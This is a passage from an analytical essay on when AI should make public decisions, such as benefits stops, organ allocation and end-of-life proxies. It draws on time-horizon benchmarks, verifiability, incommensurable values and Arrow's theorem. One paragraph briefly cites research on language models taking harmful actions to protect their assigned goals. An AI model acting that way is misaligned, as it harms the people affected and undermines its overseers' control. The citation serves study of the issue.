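where T is the 50% horizon and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's original figures for GPT-5, as reported by tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, a series of forum comments, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points give a k of about 0.8. Extending the curve gives a horizon of about nine minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%. METR did not report those last two figures, and the curve may be wrong so far from its middle, but they show how much the horizon depends on the reliability a user needs. A programmer who can test the code may be happy with an AI that fails half the time. A benefits office that stops people's rent money cannot be.

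The horizon has grown quickly at any given level of reliability. METR's original chart, from 2025, showed it doubling about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for recent models. At that pace, the horizon grows eightfold in a year. If an agency reserved all tasks longer than two hours for humans because AI failed at half of two-hour tasks, a year later AI would be failing at half of sixteen-hour tasks, and the agency would have lost its reason for the rule.

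The measurements are much less exact than the chart suggests. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human working time is also not the same as complexity in any of Wood's three senses, since a long task may consist of many easy steps.

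A larger problem is that benchmark tasks have answers that a computer can check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this favours clearly defined tasks over the messier ones in ordinary work. He cites internal OpenAI data on real research tasks, in which the length of task that its AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from METR's chart implied.

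People also remain involved in long projects at Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks there in 2026, and staff told it that research advances mainly through AI assistance, not fully autonomous AI contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also saw signs that the role of autonomous work would soon increase. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), but cautioned that its index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real gain.

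A limit based on complexity may hold for longer in office work than on benchmarks, but it still needs frequent revision. It may also be set in the wrong place, because AI systems sometimes fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. Users may not correct for this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that made one, three or five errors in drawing ten diagrams, then let them bid for the chance to use it. The average bid fell from 27 cents to 24 and then 21 as the errors increased. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but they found no significant difference.

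### Verifiability

A better argument for treating complexity as a warning is that mistakes in a complex task can be hard for anyone to find, however capable the machine is. But then the property that matters is verifiability, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines separately from complexity as how difficult and costly it is to validate an outcome.

How complex a task is often doesn't match how hard its result is to check. A work schedule for forty benefits officers with different hours may take a day to devise, but a computer can check in a second that it breaks no rule. Deciding whether the woman is telling the truth about her sister's loans may take a minute, and nobody may ever find out whether the decision was right. A designer who reserves complex tasks for people would have them write the schedule and might automate the judgement of her honesty,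 while one who goes by verifiability would automate the schedule and leave that judgement to a person.

Verifiability should also remain a useful criterion for longer than complexity, because it affects how AI systems improve. Developers have made much of their progress in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Newsroom America reports that this is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included some tasks of this kind. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only a few tasks, and a later model may do better on them, but people will need longer than in coding or mathematics to confirm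 that it has.

Low verifiability also makes human review less useful. Let e be the share of a program's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f,

so review helps only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f. Suppose the program is wrong in 10% of cases, and the officer corrects half of its errors and spoils 2% of its correct decisions. Review then reduces the error rate to 6.8%. If the files become so hard to check that she corrects only 15% of errors and spoils 5% of correct decisions, review raises the error rate to 13%. Review can also become harmful because the program improves. If the program is wrong in only 2% of cases, even the officer who corrects half of its errors and spoils 2% of its correct decisions would raise the error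 rate to about 3%.

These numbers are invented, but Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that reviewers can have little room to improve on a model's answers. They gave a language model and more than 420 people 1,886 questions, on subjects from general facts to detecting deception. After they excluded one set of questions that was too easy for the model, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of the human raters 49.9%. The model was wrong and the people right in only 8.9% of cases. Using the model's and the people's confidence to decide which questions to send to people raised accuracy to just 69.3%, partly because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

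Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were correct and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong. The participants came from an online platform, and specialists might catch more mistakes. But people improved mostly by accepting correct suggestions, which is of little use to an agency that employs them to catch the model's errors.

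Designers can make some decisions easier to check by splitting them into parts. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He and Gadiraju (2025) had 233 people check claims that contained several facts. When the AI's advice was misleading, people did better working in steps than making a single decision. Xu and colleagues also split questions into parts and asked people about the parts on which the model was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not raise it on deception, possibly because the parts concerned the subject of a conversation and not whether the AI was being deceptive. A benefits program could list each deposit, the rule it applied and the resulting sum. The officer could then check every line, but she would still not know whether the woman was telling the truth about the loans.

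An agency can also thoroughly investigate a random sample of cases, including those in which the program found nothing wrong. This would show how often the program and the officers make mistakes and give them feedback they otherwise lack, though it would not verify the decisions outside the sample.

Giving a decision to a person does not make it possible to check. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that tasks that are hard to verify need either highly trusted delegates or expensive oversight, and their delegates may be people or machines. For example, an officer who has never learned which claimants were lying deserves that trust no more than an untested program does. To justify keeping such decisions with her, the agency needs either evidence from similar cases that someone did check, or a reason why a person should answer for the decision even if she is no more likely than the program to get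 it right.

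## What if the values at stake cannot be weighed on one scale?

Some decisions stay hard even when everyone knows the facts. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to look after his elderly mother. Even if a machine had predicted exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how unhappy his mother would be without him, he might still have found neither option better.

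Some value conflicts are easy to resolve. Protecting tenants can conflict with saving public money, but a benefits office that could prevent a hundred wrongful evictions by spending a few dollars on reminder letters would have little trouble deciding to send them. In the hard conflicts, no exchange rate between the values seems correct. Several philosophers argue that AI systems, at least as developers now build them, cannot handle these conflicts properly.

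### The small improvement test

Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. When someone cannot choose between two options, the small improvement test can check whether the options are tied. Suppose the Free French offer the student a slightly more useful post. If fighting and staying at home had been exactly tied, this would make fighting the better option. But the student would probably be as torn as before, which suggests that the options were never tied.

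In general, let A and B be the two options and A+ a slightly better version of A.

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, because it is better than A. This contradicts step 3, so A and B are not equally good.

The test alone does not rule out ignorance. Suppose there is a correct answer, but the student knows only that fighting is somewhere between ten points worse and ten points better than staying. Improving it by one point would leave him still unsure. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, therefore uses an example in which the chooser has nothing left to find out. A diner is choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to her now. She tries both, and neither tastes better. She then adds enough whipped cream to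 clearly improve the pie, but it still does not taste better than the sorbet. She can hardly be wrong about her own taste by that much, so ignorance does not explain the difficulty. Chang makes the same point about a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

A minority of philosophers, called epistemicists, still hold that hard choices are hard only because people don't know enough. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang (2025) rejects this view without arguing against it. If the epistemicists are right, there is a correct exchange rate between a mother's happiness and the war effort, but nobody knows it. Value conflict would then be a kind of uncertainty, and there would be some reason to let a machine decide if it estimated the rate better than people do. But it is unclear how anyone could check the machine's estimate, because no later event would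 reveal the correct rate.

### Options that are on a par

Chang uses "incommensurable" in a narrower sense, for things that no common unit can measure. She points out that lacking a common unit does not by itself make a choice hard. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement, but the achievement obviously contributes more to a person's life.

She also denies that hard choices are hard because the options cannot be compared at all. If they couldn't be, nobody could have better reason overall to choose one option than the other, and choosing would be outside the scope of reason. Yet people deliberate between careers and sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to choose one.

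Her own explanation is that the options are on a par. She describes the difference between two options by whether it favours one of them and whether it has any size, which gives four relations instead of the usual three.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is the difference greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | Yes, A | Yes |
| A is worse than B | Yes, B | Yes |
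| A and B are equally good | No | No |
| A and B are on a par | No | Yes |

Chang argues that two values can differ by some amount without either being greater. This sounds odd because weights and lengths do not differ in this way, but Chang sees no reason to expect values to behave like weights, since values also differ in quality. A thimbleful of sorbet gives less pleasure overall than a generous slice of pie, so the two desserts are comparable. With ordinary portions, the pleasures are too different in kind to be equal, but neither is greater.

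In Chang's view, a person facing such a choice can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. The student might commit to being a son who stays, which would give him a reason to stay that he did not have before. He could also drift into staying without committing to it, but he would then miss the chance to decide what kind of person to be.

### Goodman's limit on AI

Bryce Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that parity sets a limit that better technology cannot remove. Developers train a machine-learning system with an objective function, which ranks results by giving each a single number. But numbers cannot represent parity. If neither A nor B is better, they must have the same number. A+, a slightly improved version of A, must then have a higher number than both. But in a hard choice, A+ is not better than B.

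Goodman thinks this also undermines inverse reinforcement learning, a popular plan for teaching AI what people value. The system observes what people do and infers the reward function that would explain it. If people form some of their preferences as they choose, there is no complete function to find. Goodman cites the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who describe how people express systematically different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options or to price each one.

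Goodman's main example is a program that recommends job candidates. Its designers want it to treat men and women fairly, but a survey he cites lists more than twenty definitions of fairness, and some of them conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified. A perfect program would recommend those 75 people. Its error rates for men and women would be equal, which satisfies one definition, but it would recommend men at twice the rate of women, which violates another. To recommend men and women at the same rate, it would have to reject qualified men or recommend unqualified women. Goodman argues that some of these definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one, which an AI system can then apply.

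The conflict between the definitions does not prove that they are on a par, because one might be better for hiring and another for medical screening. Long disagreement about fairness doesn't prove it either, because people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. And if the definitions are on a par, the choice that Goodman reserves for people is which definition to use. People could make that choice once, before the program reads its first application.

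His claim that AI cannot resolve hard choices also depends on the system using a single number for each option, but designers can build systems that use several.

### Why an optimiser cannot recognise a hard choice

Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, examines the methods engineers use for systems with more than one objective. One is scalarisation, which combines the objectives into one number by giving each a weight. A self-driving car, for example, repeatedly chooses a path by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives reliably. According to Wang, nobody claims that the weights express a defensible view of how to distribute risk between passengers, pedestrians and other drivers.

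Scalarisation assumes that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Decision theorists call this assumption completeness. Incommensurable options violate it, so a program that has only a total score for each path cannot detect that two paths are incommensurable, however close their scores are.

The other method is to find the Pareto frontier, the options that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another. Wang's example is a holiday in either Lisbon, which is cheaper, or Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Both cities are on the frontier, and the program stops without ranking them. But the frontier also includes options that are easy to choose between, so stopping there is not always right, even if it seems right for hard choices. For example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are both on the frontier, because only the second provides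 cake.

The frontier doesn't distinguish hard choices from ties either. Suppose one shopper would be equally happy with three apples and four oranges or with one apple and seven oranges. If someone added an apple to either bundle, she would take that one. Another shopper cannot choose between the bundles, and still could not if someone added an apple to one of them. The bundles are tied for the first shopper and incommensurable for the second, but both are on the frontier for each shopper.

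A program also cannot identify a hard choice by measuring its own uncertainty. A model may give each of two options a 50% probability of being chosen because it lacks information or because the options are tied. Wang concludes that a system designed only to optimise cannot identify hard choices, and calls this the Identification Problem.

The second difficulty is the Resolution Problem. Wang says that a person resolves a hard choice by deliberating until they prefer one option, without learning any new facts. The student might reconsider what he owes his family and come to prefer staying. A machine can pick an option at random or apply a fixed set of weights, but that is not resolution in this sense. Wang claims that no known technology lets an AI system revise its objectives as people do, based on expert opinion rather than a proof. Some systems can adjust their own reward functions, but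 only under learning rules that their designers set.

Wang is also unsure whether anyone should build a system that could change its objectives to settle a hard choice. Such a system might change them in ways that harm people, and its decisions would be harder to explain.

This is a demanding standard for people too. A benefits officer with forty files to finish may follow the custom of her office without changing her priorities. Reserving the decision for her gives her the chance to deliberate but does not ensure that she will. It is also less clear that she should resolve it as the student does, because he is deciding how to live his own life, while she is deciding whether someone else keeps her flat. If a woman lost her allowance because the officer had become a stricter person that afternoon, that would be a poor explanation to give her.

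### Where the value judgement lies in liver allocation

In many public decisions, people make the hard choice when they write the rule, not when they apply it. Wang illustrates this with a 2020 study by Bertsimas and colleagues, *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Transplant Access*, about how far a liver should travel from a deceased donor to a patient. If livers can travel further, the sickest patients have a better chance of getting one wherever they live, but longer trips increase the medical risk and the cost.

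One of the rules in the study ranks every patient in the country by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. In an invented example, one patient has an urgency score of 34 and is 500 miles from the liver, while another scores 30 and is 50 miles from it. With a penalty of one point per 100 miles, the patients score 29 and 29.5, so the nearer patient gets the liver. With a penalty of one point per 200 miles, they score 31.5 and 29.75, so the sicker patient gets it. Once someone has set the penalty, each allocation is arithmetic, and having a surgeon deliberate over it would mostly add delay and inconsistency.

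Bertsimas and colleagues used historical records of American transplants to simulate hundreds of versions of such rules under seven distribution schemes. For each version, they recorded the number of deaths, how much access varied between regions, how far the organs travelled and how sick the recipients were. They could then discard any rule that was worse than another on some of these measures and better on none. The remaining rules formed a Pareto frontier, where a policymaker could reduce inequality between regions only by accepting, for example, more deaths or longer journeys. The researchers left that choice to transplant policymakers.

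The simulations were essential here. Without them, a committee might have argued about equity and efficiency in the abstract, or picked a rule that was worse than another in every respect. But the simulations could not establish how many additional deaths a given reduction in regional inequality was worth. Whoever set the penalty made that decision, so a law requiring a human to approve each liver allocation would involve the person too late.

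### Detecting hard choices with several sets of weights

Wang proposes a design that might solve the Identification Problem, in which a system contains several models that weigh the same values slightly differently, each representing one acceptable trade-off. If every model ranks the same option highest, the system chooses it; otherwise, it flags the choice as hard. Wang bases the design on a theory by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a conflicted person to a jury whose members rank the options differently.

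Suppose a benefits office must either continue a woman's housing allowance (option A) or reduce it (option B). In this invented example, continuing it scores 0.80 for her welfare and 0.30 for protecting public money, while reducing it scores 0.40 and 0.72. If both values have a weight of 0.5, A totals 0.55 and B totals 0.56, so a model that picks the higher total would reduce the allowance. The officer then learns that the woman's son could stay at his school if they kept the flat, which raises A's welfare score to 0.83 and its total to 0.565. The same model would now continue the allowance. The decision rests on a difference of 0.01 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

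The table shows results for three models that weight the woman's welfare at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, with totals rounded to three decimal places.

| Weight on her welfare | A | A after the improvement | B | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.539 | 0.576 | B | B |
| 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.565 | 0.560 | B | A |
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.592 | 0.544 | A | A |

The models give different results both before and after the improvement, so the system flags the choice both times, which matches the small improvement test. If A's first score rose to 0.92, the improvement would be large enough for all three models to rank continuing the allowance first. If the two options had identical scores on both values, they would tie in every model.

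The result depends on which weights the designer considers acceptable. Before the improvement, A exceeds B whenever the weight on the woman's welfare is above about 0.512. If the office had used weights from 0.52 to 0.55, every model would have continued the allowance and the system would have flagged nothing. The designer's choice of how wide to make the range is a value judgement, and it determines how many cases the system treats as hard.

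The flag also cannot show why the models disagree. Wang distinguishes the proposal from robust optimisation, where engineers use a range of weights because they do not know which is correct. In Wang's ensemble, no single weight is correct. But the two systems could contain the same weights and flag the same cases. Whether a flag means that the correct weight is unknown or that none exists depends on why people chose those weights. Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and does not test whether it would work in practice.

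### Stopping to ask a person

In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter on AI and morality, Chang argues that machines should recognise hard choices, stop and wait for a person's input. She rejects a ban on machines that make decisions for people, doubting that any government could enforce one worldwide. She also notes that banks have let algorithms decide on mortgages for years.

Chang has since led a project at Oxford to develop such systems. According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, the team is working on a recruitment program that would flag a choice between two differently qualified candidates. The hiring committee would then say which values matter most in that case, and its answer would shape how the program handles later cases. The team is also prototyping an app that helps people work through hard choices in their own lives. The project was due to last one year and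 used simplified models, so it can show at most that the idea is feasible on a small scale.

Chang holds that how the options compare in a hard choice never by itself justifies flipping a coin, though other reasons, such as saving time, might. Wang agrees about Sartre's student but thinks a coin is appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday. The disagreement matters for AI because a machine can flip a coin. If Chang is right, every hard choice gives some reason to ask a person, whereas on Wang's view only some do, and a designer needs another criterion, such as how much the choice matters, to tell which. Wang's view fits ordinary behaviour better, since people who pick a holiday at random do not seem to have done anything wrong.

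Waiting for a person can also be worse than choosing imperfectly. A self-driving car that handed every hard trade-off back to the driver would be useless and sometimes dangerous. Wang makes the same point about automated trading and some medical and military systems. People have also long relied on ordinary programs that cannot recognise hard choices. Wang thinks the problem is more serious with AI agents because they have more general tasks and less direct supervision. He recommends concentrating on decisions that are neither very frequent nor very fast.

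People can settle the weights in advance when there is no time to ask, and often even when there is. The benefits office should stop a payment when the probability that the woman is not entitled to it exceeds h/(g + h), where h is the harm of a wrongful stop and g is the gain from a rightful one. Suppose the office considers any ratio of h to g between 3 and 9 acceptable. The threshold can then be anywhere from 75% to 90%. A program could continue payments below 75% and stop them above 90%, because those decisions would be the same under every acceptable ratio. Between those figures, the decision depends on which ratio is used. The office could send those cases to officers, or it could publish a threshold of 85% and let the program decide them all.

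An 85% threshold is no easier to justify than an 84% one, so a woman at 86% might reasonably complain that she lost her allowance because of an arbitrary line. But legislatures draw similar lines when they set a voting age, and a published line at least treats identical cases alike. If officers decided these cases, one woman might keep her flat because her officer was lenient, which is also arbitrary and much harder to notice. When values cannot be weighed on one scale, people therefore have a strong reason to choose the rule themselves, but only a weak reason to decide each case under it, unless cases differ in ways the rule cannot anticipate.

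### How language models behave when principles conflict

Wang's argument about optimisers does not apply directly to language models. If asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, a language model may well reply that the choice is hard and explain what each city offers. Wang considers this role-play, because the model predicts text and has no holiday or money of its own at stake. That may not matter to a designer who only wants to know when to involve a person, because a model that accurately predicted which choices people find hard would still be useful.

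The greater obstacle is the data, because a record of a choice does not show how the person reached it. Someone who chooses Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and come to prefer it after some thought. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual method of collecting data for training AI to follow human values, because it makes people state a preference and does not let them say that two answers are incomparable. An "incommensurable" button would help only if people could tell incommensurability apart from being unsure or indifferent. Wang doubts that most could, and worries that relying on a few trained experts would be undemocratic.

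Research on what models do has a similar limitation. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that models have structured priorities when values conflict, but that these priorities depend on how researchers elicit them. In one of those studies, from 2025, researchers made models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility model to the answers. Because the models had to pick one outcome each time, this method could not reveal that a model treated two outcomes as incommensurable. If a model's priorities change with the form of the question, an agency cannot assume that a test will predict how the model treats real files.

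Buyl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied the room for judgement that remains when a model's principles do not settle what it should do. Wang notes that they define these situations by conflicts between principles, which would cover most points on a Pareto frontier. For example, a principle of maximising apples conflicts with a principle of maximising oranges over the two fruit bundles, whether the shopper finds the bundles tied, incommensurable or easy to choose between.

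*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compares how six models responded to 100 requests involving conflicts of values. Claude Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question instead of answering on 60% of them, and Llama 3.3 70B did so on 42%. The other four, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so on no more than 5% and fully complied with at least 93%. An agency that wants a program to pause at value conflicts would therefore get very different results depending on which model it bought. However, a clarifying question does not prove that the model detected a hard choice. The model may have asked because the request was vague, and a conflict of values can have an easy answer.

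Another possibility is to look for the conflict inside the model. Some developers write a "constitution" that specifies how a model should trade off values such as honesty and helpfulness. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) estimated how strongly a model's internal activity favoured each of two conflicting values, and used the difference to predict which would prevail. Given one case where a value prevailed and one where it lost, the method correctly identified which was which about 69% to 81% of the time across five models, compared with 50% for guessing, even for pairs of values it had not been trained on. By altering one small model's internal activity, they also shifted its trade-offs in the intended direction for all eight pairs they tested.

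Such a method might help a developer notice that a model favours helpfulness more than its constitution allows. But the difference between two numbers can only be positive, negative or zero, so a reading near zero could mean a tie, a hard choice or a poor measurement. Wang found the same problem with optimisers.

### An AI proxy for end-of-life decisions

Deciding whether to accept more suffering for a chance of a longer life closely resembles the choice Sartre's student faced. In advance care planning, people record their wishes about such decisions in case they later become too ill to make them. Relatives who then have to speak for them get their wishes wrong in about a third of cases, according to research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026). Sim, Foong and colleagues built ACPAgent, a prototype based on the language model GPT-4o, to explore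 whether an AI could act as a proxy instead.

Fifteen people aged 40 or over took part in workshops in Singapore. They told the agent which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and rated from 1 to 10 how they would trade a longer life against pain and against cost. They then considered five situations, including a treatable infection, incurable cancer and a final illness in which relatives disagreed. In each, participants first decided whether they would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. The agent then gave its recommendation and reasons, and participants said whether they agreed.

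Participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations (86.7%), but the researchers asked them only after they had read the agent's reasons. In 19 cases the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and in 9 of those the participant then accepted its recommendation. The agent therefore matched people's original choices in 56 of 75 cases, or about 75%, which is the fairer measure of how well it would have represented someone who could no longer speak.

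The nine changes of mind are difficult to interpret. The agent's reasons may have helped people to deliberate and form a preference, as Chang and Wang think people should in a hard choice. One participant said that the agent gave her words for what she was feeling. Alternatively, the agent may have persuaded people who had no firm preference and would have accepted good reasons for either answer. The study could not distinguish between these explanations, partly because participants could answer only yes or no. One participant said this put him in a difficult position, because his answers were "yes" and "no" with conditions.

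The results also suggest that people may struggle to settle the weights in advance. Nine of the fifteen participants changed at least one of their stated preferences between situations. Their preferred activities were fairly stable, but their goals of care and their ratings for pain and cost were not. One woman lowered both ratings from 5 to 1 after imagining a long stay in a nursing home. Transplant officials can revise a distance penalty when they see its effects, but if a patient has lost the capacity to decide, the agent would go on applying her old rating for pain.

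Participants disagreed about how much authority the agent should have. One preferred it to relatives who would want her kept alive no matter what, and to doctors who she believed would have to resuscitate her. Others wanted a doctor or family member to make the final decision. Sim and colleagues favour an intermediate role in which the agent acts as an advocate, presenting the patient's values and earlier reasoning to the people who decide. This would give a daughter at the bedside more information than a ticked box on a form. She would still have to judge whether her mother would have given the same answer once she knew what this illness was like.

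## Who should decide when the people affected disagree?

A daughter speaking for her mother has to work out only one person's wishes, but a city council deciding how to spend a housing budget has thousands of residents to consider, many of whom want incompatible things. Even if a program could learn what every resident wants, that information alone would not determine what the city as a whole prefers, because there is no collective preference until somebody decides how to combine the individual ones.

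Disagreement between people is a different problem from a conflict of values within one person. Sartre's student could resolve his conflict by committing to one option, but a tenant cannot commit a taxpayer across town to paying for her flat. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) applies Chang's idea of a hard choice to groups. It argues that these choices are political because the people involved differ in their interests, power and ideas of what the problem is. It also distinguishes standards that a system has yet to learn from standards that nobody has agreed on. More behavioural data can help a system learn an existing standard, but it can't make people agree on one.

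### A vote without a winner

Suppose the city can afford only one of three measures: higher housing allowances, new flats or a tax cut. Three groups of equal size rank them as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants with an allowance | Higher allowances | New flats | Tax cut |
| Taxpayers | Tax cut | Higher allowances | New flats |
| Families waiting for a flat | New flats | Tax cut | Higher allowances |

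Each ranking makes sense. The taxpayers prefer higher allowances to new flats because a later council can lower an allowance but cannot easily recover the cost of a building. The waiting families receive no allowance and fear that higher allowances for others would push up rents.

The council then votes on two measures at a time. Higher allowances beat new flats because tenants and taxpayers prefer them. New flats beat a tax cut with the votes of tenants and waiting families. But a tax cut beats higher allowances with the votes of taxpayers and waiting families. Whichever measure the city adopts, two-thirds of the voters would prefer one of the others. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

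If the council votes on two measures and then puts the winner up against the third, the order of the votes determines the result. Starting with allowances against flats leads to a tax cut. Starting with flats against a tax cut leads to higher allowances, and starting with a tax cut against allowances leads to new flats. A program can't avoid the problem by learning what the majority prefers, because it would have to score allowances above flats, flats above a tax cut, and a tax cut above allowances, which is impossible.

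### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty is not limited to majority voting. His theorem concerns any rule that turns the rankings of two or more people into a single ranking for the group, when there are at least three options. The group's ranking must be consistent, so if it places A above B and B above C, it must place A above C. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

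- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- How the group ranks A against B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on what anyone thinks of C.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.

Every voting method therefore has a drawback. Voting on pairs can produce an inconsistent ranking, as it did in the housing vote. A points count always produces a consistent ranking, but it violates the third condition. Suppose five councillors give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three of them rank the measures in the order allowances, flats, tax cut, and two in the order flats, tax cut, allowances. Flats win with 7 points, against 6 for allowances and 2 for the tax cut. If the council drops the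 tax cut, which nobody ranked first, allowances beat flats by three votes to two.

Some disagreements avoid the problem because they don't need the first condition to hold in full. If the council is choosing only the size of the allowance, and everyone prefers amounts closer to their own favourite, majority voting can't produce a cycle.

A council could also ask how strongly people feel, information that Arrow's theorem leaves out. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 10 that match the three groups' rankings.

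| Measure | Tenants | Taxpayers | Waiting families | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher allowances | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| New flats | 5 | 1 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| Tax cut | 2 | 9 | 2 | 13 | 2 |

A council that wants the highest total score would raise allowances, while one that wants to do the best for whichever group is least satisfied would cut taxes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that developers of an early AI mediator experimented with both kinds of rule. They warn that such rules assume strength of feeling can be compared between people, and that the rules may reward exaggeration. If the waiting families exaggerated by rating new flats 10 instead of 8, flats would have the highest total score.

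The theorem shows that no method of combining preferences is neutral. Somebody has to choose one, and people who lose under it can reasonably ask who chose it and why. This applies to committees as well as programs, since a chair who sets the order of the votes can influence the result as much as a programmer who picks a points count. So none of this shows that people should decide instead of machines.

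### Channels for dissent

Dobbe and colleagues argue that developers should not make these choices on other people's behalf, and that the people affected should be able to object at every stage of a system's development. In a housing program, the developers define the problem and choose which facts the program can represent, what it optimises and how to test it. If the program has no way to record a loan between sisters, a tenant's explanation of one will not affect the result. Once the program is running, the agency has to decide what a tenant can do when it fails her.

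At that last stage, Dobbe and colleagues want people to have both "exit" and "voice". Exit means switching to an alternative, as someone who dislikes a shopping app can do. A tenant cannot get her allowance from another agency, so she depends on voice, which means being able to raise a concern in public and have the agency consider it. This draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that dissent is how a democracy learns that a policy needs changing. If the parties can't agree and dissent persists, Dobbe and colleagues want to preserve the option of not building the system at all.

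Not building the program is also a choice. If the present system pays some tenants late and others not at all, a right to block its replacement helps whoever benefits from the delays. Channels for dissent can also be easier to use for people with more time, money or knowledge of the process. Dobbe and colleagues offer a conceptual framework rather than a tested procedure, and they acknowledge a tension between including enough people and reaching a decision. Their argument supports giving the people affected a say in how developers design a program. As with liver allocation, having an official approve each decision afterwards would be too late to give them that say.

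### What members of the public said

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) examines what people think about such decisions. It draws on five three-hour workshops held in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants heard a presentation about AI, then discussed invented scenarios about diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and identifying suspects. Each scenario offered three systems, and participants mostly had to trade accuracy against explanations, appeals or oversight.

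The participants generally thought AI was good at mechanical tasks and bad at moral judgements. One German participant gave a version of the disagreement criterion, reasoning that if people can't agree on how much power the police should have, there is no point in involving AI. But the police will have some power whether or not people agree, so this is at most an argument about who should decide how much.

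Participants also valued being able to ask for an exception. An American described getting different answers from a credit card company depending on who picked up the phone, and saw this as a reason to involve people. A British participant who had worked in social housing was happy for a chatbot to explain how to pay rent but wanted a human to deal with tenants who couldn't. Woodruff and colleagues call this "negotiability", the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the official criteria even when the decision was correct under them.

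Negotiability, like leaving borderline cases to individual officers, can make decisions inconsistent. A persuasive tenant may get an exception while a quieter one in the same position never learns that she could have asked. Woodruff and colleagues recognise that institutions often automate precisely to remove this inconsistency.

The participants did not want people to decide everything. Many preferred the most accurate system for diagnosing a stroke, and some saw no need for a human to review a parking fine. These were small groups discussing hypothetical systems, so their views can't be generalised to whole countries. The workshops also took place before language models that can respond to an excuse became common. Still, they suggest that people may reject a decision they had no chance to argue with, even if an expert would call it correct.

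### Programs that apply an agreed rule

People can also argue about the rule first and then let a program apply it. In the early 2000s, patients and others in the United States objected that the system for allocating kidneys might be unfair to older people and overlook medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, the authorities adopted a new formula that weighs ten variables. Tessler and colleagues note that doctors and patient groups widely praised the formula, but that the process took 20 years.

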